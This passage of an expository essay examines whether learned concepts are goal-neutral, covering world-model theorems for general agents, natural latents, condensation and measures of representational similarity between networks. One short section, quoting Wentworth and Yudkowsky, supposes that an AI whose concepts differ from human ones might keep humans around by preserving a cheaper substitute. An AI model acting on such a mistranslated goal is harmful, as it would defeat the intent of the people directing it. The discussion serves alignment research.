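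A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between sequences. Its depth n is the number of steps. Over all goals up to depth n, the agent's failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible.

The proof recovers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often clearing the plot brings up milkweed. We ask the agent to achieve either of two outcomes over the next 100 clearings: milkweed comes up at most k times, or more than k times. The agent's first action must commit it to one outcome, and a competent agent chooses the likelier one. If we raise k and the agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at about 30, the probability of milkweed is about 0.3. We could reconstruct the whole model by repeating this for every state and action, without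 looking inside the agent.

If P is the true probability, the estimate's error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the bound is about 0.24 at depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that fails often must therefore have learned an accurate model if it can achieve very long goals at all. It may still know little about rare events, because if P is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is nearly five times P. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only the immediate result of one action, its behaviour need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

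They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot observe everything. The new proof for random behaviour requires a failure rate below one half. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reviews a parallel result, which shows that agents that have to cope with changes to the environment instead of new goals must learn an approximate model of causes. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with these changes requires more knowledge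 than pursuing new goals. If two things always change together, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing which of them causes the other, but if somebody interferes with one of them, the agent may need to know.

The theorem takes the list of states as given, which is its main limitation for the question of concepts. We needed goals that mention milkweed to recover the probability of milkweed. An agent could perform perfectly on every goal about seedlings and grown plants while its behaviour revealed nothing about species. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy determines a model. Richens and colleagues caution that it does not show whether the agent uses one to plan. The agent's concepts could still differ from ours, as the bias model and the urn model of the coin differ while making the same predictions.

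### Where breadth runs out

Value equivalence, the frog simulations and the theorem about general agents all suggest that if a system's range of goals is wide enough, its concepts won't reflect any single goal. But no real agent has an unlimited range. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study agents whose choices depend only on their current state and goal. They prove that unless such an agent is optimal, no limit below 100% on its failure rate holds for all goals of unlimited depth. They therefore ask what we can infer from good performance on some goals.

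Their answer concerns one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that test a transition, we can accurately estimate that transition's probability from the agent's behaviour. For a transition probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 5% and a depth of 100, their bound on the error is about 0.02. But the agent's model of transitions that its goals never test can be completely wrong. Web tasks, for instance, often depend on one step, such as logging in or submitting a form, so an agent could do them well with a poor model of the rest of the site. The accurate parts of such a model would correspond fairly closely to what the agent's goals test.

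Limited capacity adds to the problem. An agent that can remember only one bit about each plant cannot keep two facts about it, however many goals the agent has. More memory would help, but if a designer adds goals without adding capacity, the main effect is that the agent's concepts depend on the mix of goals instead of on a single goal.

Goals outside the training range are harder to plan for because nobody can tell in advance which distinctions they will require. Suppose the farmer's robot learns a thousand tasks that all depend on plant height and soil moisture. By the standard of value equivalence, it may have only a handful of independent goals, none of which requires it to tell milkweed from lambsquarters. If the conservationist then asks it to spare the milkweed, stating the goal more carefully will not help. The robot would have to go back to its camera images and learn to tell the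 two plants apart.

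## Are there concepts that any learner would arrive at?

If the farmer's robot went back to its camera images, it might learn the botanist's two categories, or it might divide the plants in a way no botanist would recognise. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth would expect something like the botanist's categories. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world lends itself to certain summaries, and that most learning systems will come to use them, even if they have different goals.

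### The claims inside the hypothesis

The hypothesis bundles several claims that could be true or false separately. Erik and colleagues pull them apart, partly with the example of a rotating gear, which has a speed, a temperature and an enormous number of jiggling atoms. The main claims are roughly these:

- Most learners take their concepts from the same small pool of information. One may track the gear's speed and another its temperature, but none tracks the motion of one particular atom.
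- The pool contains separate concepts, with no smooth range between them. Learners use speed and temperature, and ignore mixtures such as twice the speed plus three times the temperature.
- Any sufficiently general learner can acquire any of these concepts, much as someone who has never seen snow needs only a few examples of it.
- People and machine-learning systems both belong to this group of learners.

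Wentworth proposes that the pool consists of redundant information, meaning information that can be learned from any of many separate parts of a system. For example, someone can work out how fast the gear is rotating from any small patch of it, if they know how far the patch is from the axle. They can't work out the motion of a single atom from distant patches, because noise wipes out most details as effects spread.

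This would explain why learners with different goals might need the same summaries. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, as would a dog chasing the cat or a person trying to feed it. The mouse has no use for the movements of the cat's individual hairs, which never affect the mouse in a way it could predict.

Wentworth and Lorell cite language as evidence. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. That is good evidence that people converge on the same concepts, but people share a kind of brain and many needs, so separately trained neural networks are a better test of whether any learner would.

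When Erik and colleagues reviewed the mathematics behind the hypothesis in 2023, they knew of no theorem implying that different learners converge or that natural concepts form a discrete set. The definitions picked out all the redundant information without dividing it into concepts. The hypothesis also allows a learner's values to shift the best boundary for a concept slightly, as long as neighbouring concepts don't blend into one another.

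### Yudkowsky's alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, has predicted that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". Wentworth quotes this prediction in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) and believes that his disagreement with it accounts for most of the difference between their forecasts. He gives Yudkowsky's view a weight of about 10–20%, and says that if it is correct, a 99% probability of doom is reasonable.

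He reasons that people state their instructions in human concepts. Unless people can translate those concepts faithfully into the system's ontology, it can't reliably follow the instructions, however obedient it is. A system with the goal of keeping humans around would preserve whatever its own nearest category covered, and might replace us with something else in that category that took fewer resources to keep.

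Yudkowsky's reply to the post was less sweeping than the passage. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects larger differences from human concepts in those that concern what the system can do, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. A system with no sense of effort may have no category for "easy to understand" and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. He considers human values heavily reflective too, so it matters whether models learn them.

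One commenter objected that human internals also affect human behaviour, so a system that predicts people will need concepts for those internals. This seems right, but such a system would be in the alien botanist's position. It might use the concepts only to predict people, while sorting its own problems quite differently.

### Two models of the same gas

The dispute would be easier to settle with a proof of when one mind's concepts must appear in another's. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper gives one for a restricted case. In that case, Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain the observations with different latent variables. Alice wants to know which of her latents Bob's must contain.

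Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed molecular states of two well-separated chunks of gas in a sealed container. Measuring one chunk helps predict the other because both have the same temperature. Two definitions describe how a latent variable can relate to the chunks.

A latent Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Temperature comes very close to this. Someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining those in the other.

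A latent is *redundant* if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. For example, whether the gas is above 50°C is redundant, since either chunk is enough to determine it (unless the temperature is almost exactly 50°C).

A natural latent does both. Temperature qualifies because it contains exactly the information the chunks share. "Above 50°C" contains too little, because someone who knows only this can still learn about one chunk by measuring the other. The complete state of all the gas between the chunks contains too much, because it mediates between them but can't be determined from either chunk. If the amount of gas is also unknown, the chunks share information about pressure too, and the natural latent becomes the pair of temperature and pressure, which Wentworth and Lorell used in an earlier version of the theory.

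### Why Bob's model must contain Alice's concept

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell compare the mediator to a pipe that connects X₁ and X₂. If the same information is available at both ends, it must have passed through the pipe, so someone who inspects the pipe can find it.

The exact case has a short proof. Suppose Λ mediates and R is redundant, so that R = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. Once we fix Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too. But f(X₁) and g(X₂) are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so fixing Λ fixes R.

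If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and because the theorem assumes that Bob's latents mediate, Bob's latents determine Alice's. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, and the two differ only in their labels.

Conversely, no other latent comes with this guarantee. Bob can use any mediator, and X₁ itself is one, because nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once we know it. Alice can therefore be sure of translation only if X₁ determines her latent. Bob could equally use X₂, so X₂ must determine her latent too, which makes it redundant. The proof relies on Bob making the rather odd choice to memorise half the data. If Alice knew more about him, for instance that his model is compact, she might be able to count on sharing other concepts with him.

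Real data satisfy these conditions only approximately, so the theorem comes with an error term. If the mediator leaves ε_med bits of dependence between X₁ and X₂, and neither side leaves more than ε_red bits of uncertainty about R, then the mediator leaves at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

bits of uncertainty about R. Wentworth and Lorell work this out for the coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Somebody flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. R is the median of a batch, which amounts to whether most of its flips were heads. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. The two batches usually have the same median, but they may differ if the bias is near 1/2. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias lies within 0.03 of 1/2. That has a probability of 0.06, and the uncertainty is then about 1 bit,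 which makes about 0.06 bits on average. The exact figure is 0.058, and the theorem's limit is therefore about 0.12 bits. This is roughly the uncertainty about whether something with a 1.6% chance will happen.

The theorem also applies to the urn model of the coin, which has no bias parameter p. The contents of the urn after the first 1,000 flips record the numbers of heads and tails, so they mediate between the two batches. They must therefore nearly determine whether most flips are heads, and the share of balls marked "heads" does so. A goal that refers to a coin "that mostly lands heads" therefore still makes sense in the urn model.

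*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the same reasoning to a neural network. Suppose Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them with a large, messy network. If a researcher finds activity in the network that makes the first 100 numbers independent of the next 100, Alice knows that this activity approximately encodes the die's bias.

### What the theorem leaves out

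Translation is a weaker result than convergence. If Bob stores the position and velocity of every molecule in X₁, he has a mediator that determines the temperature, but he may never have worked the temperature out. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that real systems would tend to represent natural latents directly. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it would suit a system that must pass information through a narrow channel. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it would suit a system that must cope when some of its inputs fail. Both suggestions are plausible, but Wentworth and Lorell offer them as intuitions.

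Erik and colleagues point out that information theory also doesn't account for how hard decoding is. A function can be easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stored the temperature scrambled by such a function, his latent would determine the temperature, but in practice nobody could recover the temperature from it. An AI's concepts could therefore, in principle, satisfy the theorem and still be as opaque as Yudkowsky fears.

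The theorem assumes only that Alice and Bob agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂. They may have learned from different sources and disagree about the rest of the world. But an agent's goals can affect which parts of the world it predicts. The farmer's robot makes no predictions about species, so the theorem guarantees nothing about its concept of milkweed.

There may also be no natural latent. Two flips of the coin, for example, don't have one. All four results are possible, so neither flip settles anything about the other, and only a constant is redundant. A constant doesn't mediate, because heads on the first flip raises the probability of heads on the second to 2/3. The bias explains this dependence, but one flip is far too little to reveal it. Batches of 1,000 flips come much closer to having a natural latent, because each batch gives a good estimate of the bias.

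Noisy concepts raise a related difficulty. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gives the example of a room whose temperature affects whether a mirror fogs and whether somebody has goose pimples. Neither sign reveals the exact temperature, so temperature isn't strictly redundant. But once we have seen the mirror, we may learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a stochastic natural latent. They conjectured that wherever one exists, a strictly redundant one exists too. In this example, it would be whether the temperature is one that fogs the mirror.

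Their 2025 proof contained an invalid step, and a computer-checked proof replaced it a year later. The new proof limited the strict latent's total error to 1,771 times the stochastic latent's, and later work reduced that factor to 96. Even at 96, a total error of 0.05 bits could grow to nearly 5 bits, so the result does not yet help much with concepts as rough as most everyday ones.

### Where to divide the data

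Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂, and this choice can change the answer completely. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the two as separate in space or time, though the mathematics doesn't require this.

Suppose four perfectly reliable sensors examine each of the plants described earlier, whose edibility (A) and wetness (B) are independent. Sensors 1 and 2 report whether the plant is edible, and sensors 3 and 4 report whether it is wet, so the readings are A, A, B, B.

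| Division of the sensors | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 / 2 and 4 | edibility and wetness |
| 1 / 2, 3 and 4 | edibility |
| 3 / 1, 2 and 4 | wetness |
| 1 and 2 / 3 and 4 | a constant |
| each sensor separately | none |

If each side has one sensor of each kind, either side reveals both properties, and nothing else remains to explain. If both edibility sensors are on one side, the sides have nothing in common, so a constant meets both conditions but contains no information. If every sensor is a separate part, only a constant is redundant, because an edibility sensor and a wetness sensor share nothing. That constant can't explain why sensors 1 and 2 always agree, so there is no natural latent.

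The plants, sensors and probabilities are the same in every row, so two learners could apply the theory correctly and arrive at different concepts because they divided the data differently. The earlier version of the theory partly avoids this by requiring only that a latent can still be determined when any one part of the data is missing. With four separate sensors, edibility and wetness together pass that test, since any three sensors reveal both. But somebody still has to decide what counts as one part. If sensors 1 and 2 were a single device, losing it would remove all information about edibility.

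The table helps somewhat with an older problem. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer edibility to "matched", the property of being either edible and dry or inedible and wet. But edibility and wetness are each the natural latent in a row of the table, while no division of these four sensors makes "matched" on its own the natural latent. Once the list of sensors is settled, structure in the observations can therefore favour some concepts over others without reference to goals.

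Physical space may be enough to settle the division. If there is one sensor of each kind at either end of a bench, cutting the bench in half gives edibility and wetness. Someone could move both edibility sensors to the left and get nothing, but in nature most important facts leave traces in far more than two places. Suppose that each property has n sensors and that a coin flip sends each sensor to one side or the other. The chance that both sides receive at least one sensor of each kind is

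(1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ)²

This is only 25% when n is 2, but 99.6% when n is 10. A gas has so many molecules that almost any division into large, well-separated chunks gives the same temperature. When a fact is this redundant, it hardly matters who divides the data or why, which seems to me the best reason to think that some concepts are neutral between goals.

Redescribing the data can be a bigger problem than regrouping them. Erik and colleagues imagine two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative, so you can tell the sign of both from either one. A physicist might describe the same system by its centre of mass and the displacement from one particle to the other. You can tell the sign from the centre of mass but not from the displacement, so the redundancy is gone. Both descriptions are common in physics. There is some reason to prefer the positions, because a learner's data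 come from sensors in particular places, and a particle's surroundings respond to where it is.

But space and time don't determine how far apart the two parts should be. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise makes it undetectable to anyone in another galaxy. The same applies to time. When part of a process's state persists while the rest becomes scrambled, Wentworth and Lorell expect the persistent part to be an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states. A plant's edibility and wetness both persist over a minute, but probably only its edibility persists over a month. Someone looking for kindling this afternoon has a reason to use the short interval, while someone planning next month's meals can ignore wetness. Goals can therefore affect which interval a learner uses, even though the natural latent for each interval is the same for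 everyone.

A related theory, condensation, starts from a list of questions instead of a division into parts.

### A shared stock of concepts and different goals

Many natural concepts may exist, and an agent's goals may determine which of them it uses. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) goes further and argues that when learners share concepts, it is almost entirely because they are alike. In its main example, two agents with the same senses play a game on the same grid of 36 squares, each black or white at random. An agent can move around and flip the colour of any square. The agents differ only in their goals. One scores points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, while the other scores points for white squares around the rim and black ones in the middle. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom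 half", and the second "rim" and "middle".

A defender of the hypothesis replied that narrow agents like these may well use different concepts, but that they choose them from the same discrete set. Agents whose goals require general-purpose abilities, and that acquire those abilities, should come to use nearly all of the set, even if their utility functions differ. If such agents failed to converge, that would count against the hypothesis. The defender also conceded that a capable agent could do without natural concepts by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computing power.

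The reply is hard to apply to the game. The squares start out random and independent, so knowing one half of the board doesn't help predict the other. The only natural latent is therefore a constant. The concepts "top half" and "rim" come from the scoring rules. An agent may need such concepts even though the theory of natural latents gives no reason to expect them.

Finished boards are different, because an observer who doesn't know which agent played can find out from either the left or the right half of the board. If both agents play perfectly, the player's identity determines the whole pattern. That identity is therefore a natural latent for anyone who predicts finished boards, whatever their own goals. The players' goals are now facts about the environment, as gardeners' aims are for the alien botanist.

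Differences in senses raise a similar problem. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, argued to Wentworth that a summary such as pressure and temperature is natural only relative to what an observer's senses can track. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes the point with two cameras, one of which records only black and white and so gives its owner no concept of blue. The defender of natural abstractions replied that people can't see infrared or radio waves either, but found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. This is a fair answer for a species that builds instruments, but a model trained once on a fixed set of photographs can't build a better camera.

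Limited memory is a harder problem for the hypothesis, because it affects even learners that have seen everything. When the sensors are divided so that edibility and wetness together are the natural latent, that latent takes two bits. If Bob has room for only one, he will keep whichever property is more useful to him, as in the earlier example. If he keeps edibility, his latent fails to mediate by 1 bit, because the two sides still share wetness. The theorem then allows him to be missing 1 bit of Alice's latent, which is exactly what he is missing. The guarantee weakens by the amount he has to discard, and his goals determine which part he discards.

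The defender's position still leads to a prediction about the wheat model that put every green thing other than wheat into one category. If the model has merely left out a natural concept, a sufficiently general learner should be able to learn "milkweed" from a few examples, as people do with snow. If Yudkowsky's original description is closer to the truth, the model may learn a category that matches "milkweed" for every plant in the cooperative's fields, and the conservation group may discover the difference only when it uses the model elsewhere.

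## Can a theory of concepts do without a list of questions to answer?

Condensation, a theory that Sam Eisenstat introduced in 2025, is about how to store information so that people can answer typical questions without reading all of it. Like the work on natural latents, it includes a proof that learners who meet certain conditions have roughly the same concepts. But it starts from a list of things worth knowing, and an agent's goals can affect what is on that list.

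### Storing answers in notebooks

Claude Shannon's theory of coding assumes that somebody will eventually read back everything that was encoded. In a 2025 review of Eisenstat's theory, *Condensation*, Abram Demski gives the example of Alice, who keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder. If most of them are starlings, she can save ink by naming the bird only when it is something else. More powerful compression would save more space but scramble the record, so Alice might have to decode the whole diary to find out which bird came on Tuesday.

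Demski compares condensation to running an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a tag for any of the visitor's questions. Storage is unlimited, so the only aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk fetches. Suppose the answers about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations. If both notebooks explained differential equations, the clerk would fetch the explanation twice for a visitor who asked about both subjects. If the explanation were instead in a third notebook with both tags, the clerk would fetch it only once.

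In the mathematical version, a *random variable model* is a list of variables X₁, …, Xₙ with their joint probabilities. These are the questions. A *latent variable model* adds latent variables Y_A, which are the notebooks, where A is the set of questions on the notebook's tags. The latents that carry a question's tag must together determine its answer. If a visitor asks the questions in a set Q, the simple score is

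Σ H(Y_A), over every A that includes at least one question in Q

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a variable. The conditioned score counts only the bits in each notebook that a reader could not get from broader notebooks, which have all of its tags and more. Whenever the clerk fetches a notebook, the clerk also fetches the broader ones, so a reader of the notebook on fluid mechanics also has the one on differential equations. Neither score can be lower than H(X_Q), the amount of information in the answers. A condensation is *perfect* if its conditioned score equals this minimum for every possible set of questions.

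The four plant sensors described earlier show how the scores work. Sensors 1 and 2 report whether a plant is edible, sensors 3 and 4 report whether it is wet, and the questions are what each sensor reads. The table gives the number of bits the clerk has to fetch:

| Notebooks | Ask 1 | Ask 1 and 2 | Ask 1 and 3 | Ask all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each sensor | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One for everything | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
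| One for edibility, one for wetness | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest possible | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The notebooks for edibility and wetness form a perfect condensation. The theory of natural latents yielded no latent here when each sensor was treated as a separate part, but condensation allows a summary to cover only some of the questions. Condensation also rules out "matched", the property of being edible and dry or inedible and wet. A clerk with notebooks for edibility and matching would have to fetch both to report whether a plant is wet, which takes two bits instead of one.

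### The objectivity theorem

Eisenstat (2026) describes the main result of *Concepts, information, and objectivity* as an approximate uniqueness theorem: under certain conditions, two such models "admit an approximate isomorphism", meaning each can be roughly translated into the other.

The exact version applies when Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same questions. For any set of those questions, Alice's collection consists of all her notebooks tagged with every question in the set, including notebooks with extra tags. Bob's collection is defined the same way, and each collection determines the other.

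The proof is easiest to follow with two questions. Let L be one of Alice's latents with tags for questions 1 and 2. We can work out L from the answer to either question alone, because otherwise the clerk would be fetching information that the answer doesn't contain, and the condensation wouldn't be perfect. Bob's notebooks for question 1 determine the answer to question 1, and therefore L. His notebooks for question 2 determine L in the same way. In a perfect condensation, these two collections are independent once we know the notebooks they share. The argument that Wentworth and Lorell compare to a pipe now applies, so the shared notebooks must determine L.

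Real condensations are rarely perfect, so the theorem needs error terms. Let Z₁ be all of Bob's latents with a tag for question 1, Z₂ all those with a tag for question 2, and Z₁₂ those with both. Then

H(L | Z₁₂) ≤ H(L | X₁) + H(L | X₂) + I(Z₁; Z₂ | Z₁₂)

The left side is our remaining uncertainty about Alice's concept after reading Bob's shared notebooks. The first two terms on the right are the uncertainty about the concept that remains after seeing each answer alone. The last term is the dependence between Bob's two collections that his shared notebooks do not explain. If each answer leaves 0.05 bits of uncertainty about L and the unexplained dependence is 0.02 bits, Bob's shared notebooks leave at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

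The general theorem replaces the two questions with any number of groups of questions. With k groups, there are k terms for doubt and k − 1 for dependence, and the notebooks that must contain Alice's concept are those with at least one tag from every group.

Grouping answers helps when each one reveals little, as with flips of a coin. If Alice has a latent for whether the coin favours heads, two batches of 1,000 flips are enough to show that Bob's notebooks with tags from both batches nearly determine it. Those notebooks might include an irrelevant one about only flips 7 and 1,500. We can exclude it by adding a third group that contains neither flip, but this adds two more error terms, so the guarantee weakens as we locate Alice's concept more precisely among Bob's notebooks.

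### When agents ask different questions

Eisenstat avoids calling the given variables "observable variables". Demski explains that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame, and suggests thinking of the variables as questions that interest us. Goals could then affect the concepts through which questions an agent asks or how often it asks each one.

If a perfect condensation exists, how often an agent asks each question doesn't affect which notebooks it should use. A perfect condensation keeps the amount of reading as low as possible for every set of questions, so someone who usually asks about edibility should use the same notebooks as someone who usually asks about wetness. Unlike the earlier agent with one bit of memory, each can record both properties, because the theory doesn't count storage.

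Some lists of questions have no perfect condensation, and Demski notes that some have not even an approximate one. Suppose the questions are whether a plant is edible, whether it is wet and whether it is matched. Any two answers are independent, so no notebook can usefully hold what they have in common. Yet any two answers determine the third. We can choose among four sets of notebooks, each of which costs one bit too much in a different case:

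| Notebooks | Costs one bit too many when a visitor asks |
|---|---|
| Edibility and wetness | only whether the plant is matched |
| Edibility and matching | only whether it is wet |
| Wetness and matching | only whether it is edible |
| All three | all three questions |

The best of these choices of basic concepts is the one whose hardest question to answer comes up least often. An agent that seldom needs to know only whether a plant is wet should treat edibility and matching as basic, even though the plants and the questions are the same for every agent. When an agent's goals determine how often it asks each question, its choice of concepts depends on its values.

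The list of questions itself has a more direct effect. Suppose a farmer and a conservationist deal with plants that are either milkweed or lambsquarters and either seedlings or fully grown, with all four combinations equally common. Both people sometimes need a full description of a plant. The farmer sometimes asks only about height, and the conservationist sometimes asks only about species. The farmer should have a height notebook, tagged for both the height question and the full description, and a second notebook for whatever else the full description needs.

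That second notebook could record the species, or it could record whether the plant is "either a milkweed seedling or a grown lambsquarters", because someone who knows the height can work out the species from that. Each version takes one bit, and both give a perfect condensation. The theorem doesn't settle which to use, since it guarantees agreement about a collection of notebooks and not about each notebook separately. The farmer has all the information about species but may have no concept of it, whereas the conservationist needs a notebook that records the species itself.

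The farmer and the conservationist still agree about the question they share, because both can give the full description. More generally, suppose two agents have perfect condensations of overlapping lists. If we remove the tags for each agent's private questions and throw away any notebook with no tags left, a clerk answering the shared questions still fetches the same notebooks. The remaining notebooks are therefore a perfect condensation of the shared list, so the theorem applies to them. The agents must agree on the information that any group of shared questions has in common, though they may divide it into notebooks differently. If they share only one question, they only need to agree on its answer.

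The same reasoning suggests that when an agent acquires new interests, and the longer list of questions also has a perfect condensation, the new notebooks can divide the old information more finely without contradicting the old ones. But a new question can also make a perfect condensation impossible. For example, the questions about edibility and wetness have a perfect condensation until the question about matching is added. The best choice of notebooks then depends on which questions people ask most often.

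The theory also assumes that visitors sometimes ask several questions at once. If each visitor asked only one, a clerk could keep a separate notebook for every answer and would have no reason to form shared concepts. Demski finds the assumption hard to justify, because someone who wants to know the capitals of France and Germany could call that a single question. One remedy Demski suggests is to penalize storage as well as retrieval. An agent that minimized only storage would compress everything together, and one that minimized only retrieval effort would store each answer separately, but one that balanced the two might form useful abstractions. Penalizing both seems more realistic, since storage uses resources in any real system. It would also give practical aims another way to influence the concepts, because somebody has to decide how much storage matters relative to retrieval.

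### How condensation differs from natural latents

The two theories agree when there are only two given variables. In a perfect condensation, the latent with both tags can be recovered from either variable and explains all the dependence between them, so it is a natural latent.

With more variables, condensation can describe more structure. Any natural latent gives a perfect condensation if we tag it with every question and add a notebook for each question to hold whatever else its answer needs. Conversely, all the latents in a perfect condensation that have more than one tag together form a natural latent, in the weaker sense used by the earlier version of the theory. For the four sensors, this natural latent is the pair of edibility and wetness, which condensation keeps as two concepts because they help answer different questions.

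This helps answer the objection that redundant information doesn't come divided into concepts, but the division depends on how somebody has listed the questions. If sensors 1 and 3 are one device and sensors 2 and 4 are another, and we ask only for each device's full reading, both answers contain the same two bits. One notebook with both tags is then perfect, and nothing separates edibility from wetness. Natural latents similarly depend on how the data is divided. Wentworth and Lorell hope their theory can help justify the choice of concepts in a scientific model. Both theories could do this for concepts that explain an agreed set of variables, but they offer much less help in choosing the variables.

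The two groups also describe their aims differently. According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks natural latents suggest a universally correct way to represent the world, and prefers a theory in which agents can share concepts even if no such way exists. Demski replies that the mathematics of condensation gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct, apart from differences in labelling. I think both descriptions are fair, because latents can be correct for a list of questions even if that list isn't right for everybody.

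### Using every reading as a question

One way to keep an agent's goals out of the list is to put every raw sensor reading on it, such as the colour of each pixel in a picture. The list would still depend on the sensors, but nobody would have to decide which facts about the scene were interesting.

A single pixel carries very little information about the shape of a tree, so perfect condensation is usually impossible. Almost perfect condensation is a weaker condition. Each latent must be nearly determined by any large enough subset of the readings it contributes to, and the latents must be nearly independent of one another given the broader latents they share. If different latents also contribute to distinct enough sets of readings, Alice's concepts should match Bob's one to one.

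Pictures may not meet these conditions. The number of pixels is a poor measure of how much information they contain, because a hundred neighbouring pixels contain less information about a tree's outline than a hundred scattered ones. A large branch also affects the outline of the whole tree, so it may be impossible to infer the outline without some pixels from the branch. A latent for the tree is therefore harder to separate from a latent for the branch than it would be if the branch were tiny.

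A random walk shows how agreement can weaken without disappearing. Suppose something moves one step up or down at random every second for 1,000 seconds, and the readings are its positions. Alice first stores the position at second 500, which makes the earlier and later readings independent, then divides each half the same way. Bob starts at second 520 instead. Knowing Bob's first latent leaves Alice's uncertain by about 4.5 steps, the square root of the 20 steps between them. If Bob also stores the position at second 496, the uncertainty falls to about 1.8 steps.

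A few of Bob's latents can therefore nearly determine one of Alice's, even though none of them matches it. Nothing about the walk makes second 500 a better place to divide it than second 520. An agent that had to act at second 500 would have a reason to store that position, but Alice and Bob could just as easily have picked their starting points at random.

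## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same representations?

Neural networks start training from random numbers, so two networks could end up with different concepts for arbitrary reasons, just as Alice and Bob divided the walk at different seconds. But separately trained networks are often partly alike. Whether this supports the idea of goal-neutral concepts depends on what the measurements detect and what the networks already had in common.

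### Three ways to compare two networks

A network represents an input as a list of numbers, one for the activity of each unit in a layer. Researchers can't compare two networks' lists directly, because the lists may differ in length and the units in one network may not correspond to those in the other. Instead, they compare how the networks arrange a set of inputs.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts with a table for each network, which records how similar its representations of every pair of inputs are. After subtracting the averages, it measures how well the two tables match:

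CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Here K and L are the tables, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other and 0 if ⟨K, L⟩ is 0.

A second measure counts shared nearest neighbours. For each input, researchers find the k other inputs that each network places closest to it. If k is 10 and the networks have three neighbours in common, the score for that input is 0.3.

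Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small adapter, train only the adapter, and measure how well the combined network performs.

These methods can disagree. Suppose a network stores two numbers for each plant: height (+2 for a grown plant, −2 for a seedling) and species (+1 for milkweed, −1 for lambsquarters). We can compare it with three other networks on the four kinds of plant, using one nearest neighbour:

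| Other network | CKA | Shared neighbours | Can an adapter recover both facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same numbers, axes turned by 45° | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Height as ±1, species as ±2 | 0.47 | 0 | yes |
| Height as ±2, no species | 0.97 | 1 | no |

The network that doesn't record species gets almost perfect scores, because species had little effect on distances in the original network. The one that gives species more weight gets poor scores, although an adapter could convert its numbers by doubling one and halving the other. Rotating the axes doesn't affect any of the measures, even though each number then mixes height with species. A high score is therefore weak evidence that two networks have the same concepts. Even successful stitching shows only that the adapter passed on the information the task required, so a task that depended only on height would not reveal that species was missing.

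### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design, objective or kind of training data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that what we perceive is a shadow of a deeper reality. They suggested that this happens partly because larger models perform more tasks, so their tasks increasingly overlap. This resembles the argument that a frog with many needs will come to see its pools accurately.

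Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. They gave the pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models, and found that more capable language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision networks. The agreement was modest in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one such pair, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. A score of 0.135 means that the two networks shared between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours on average.

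Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. CKA depends on width, the number of units in a layer. If two layers of d units produce independent random noise in response to n inputs, their expected CKA is roughly

d / (n + d)

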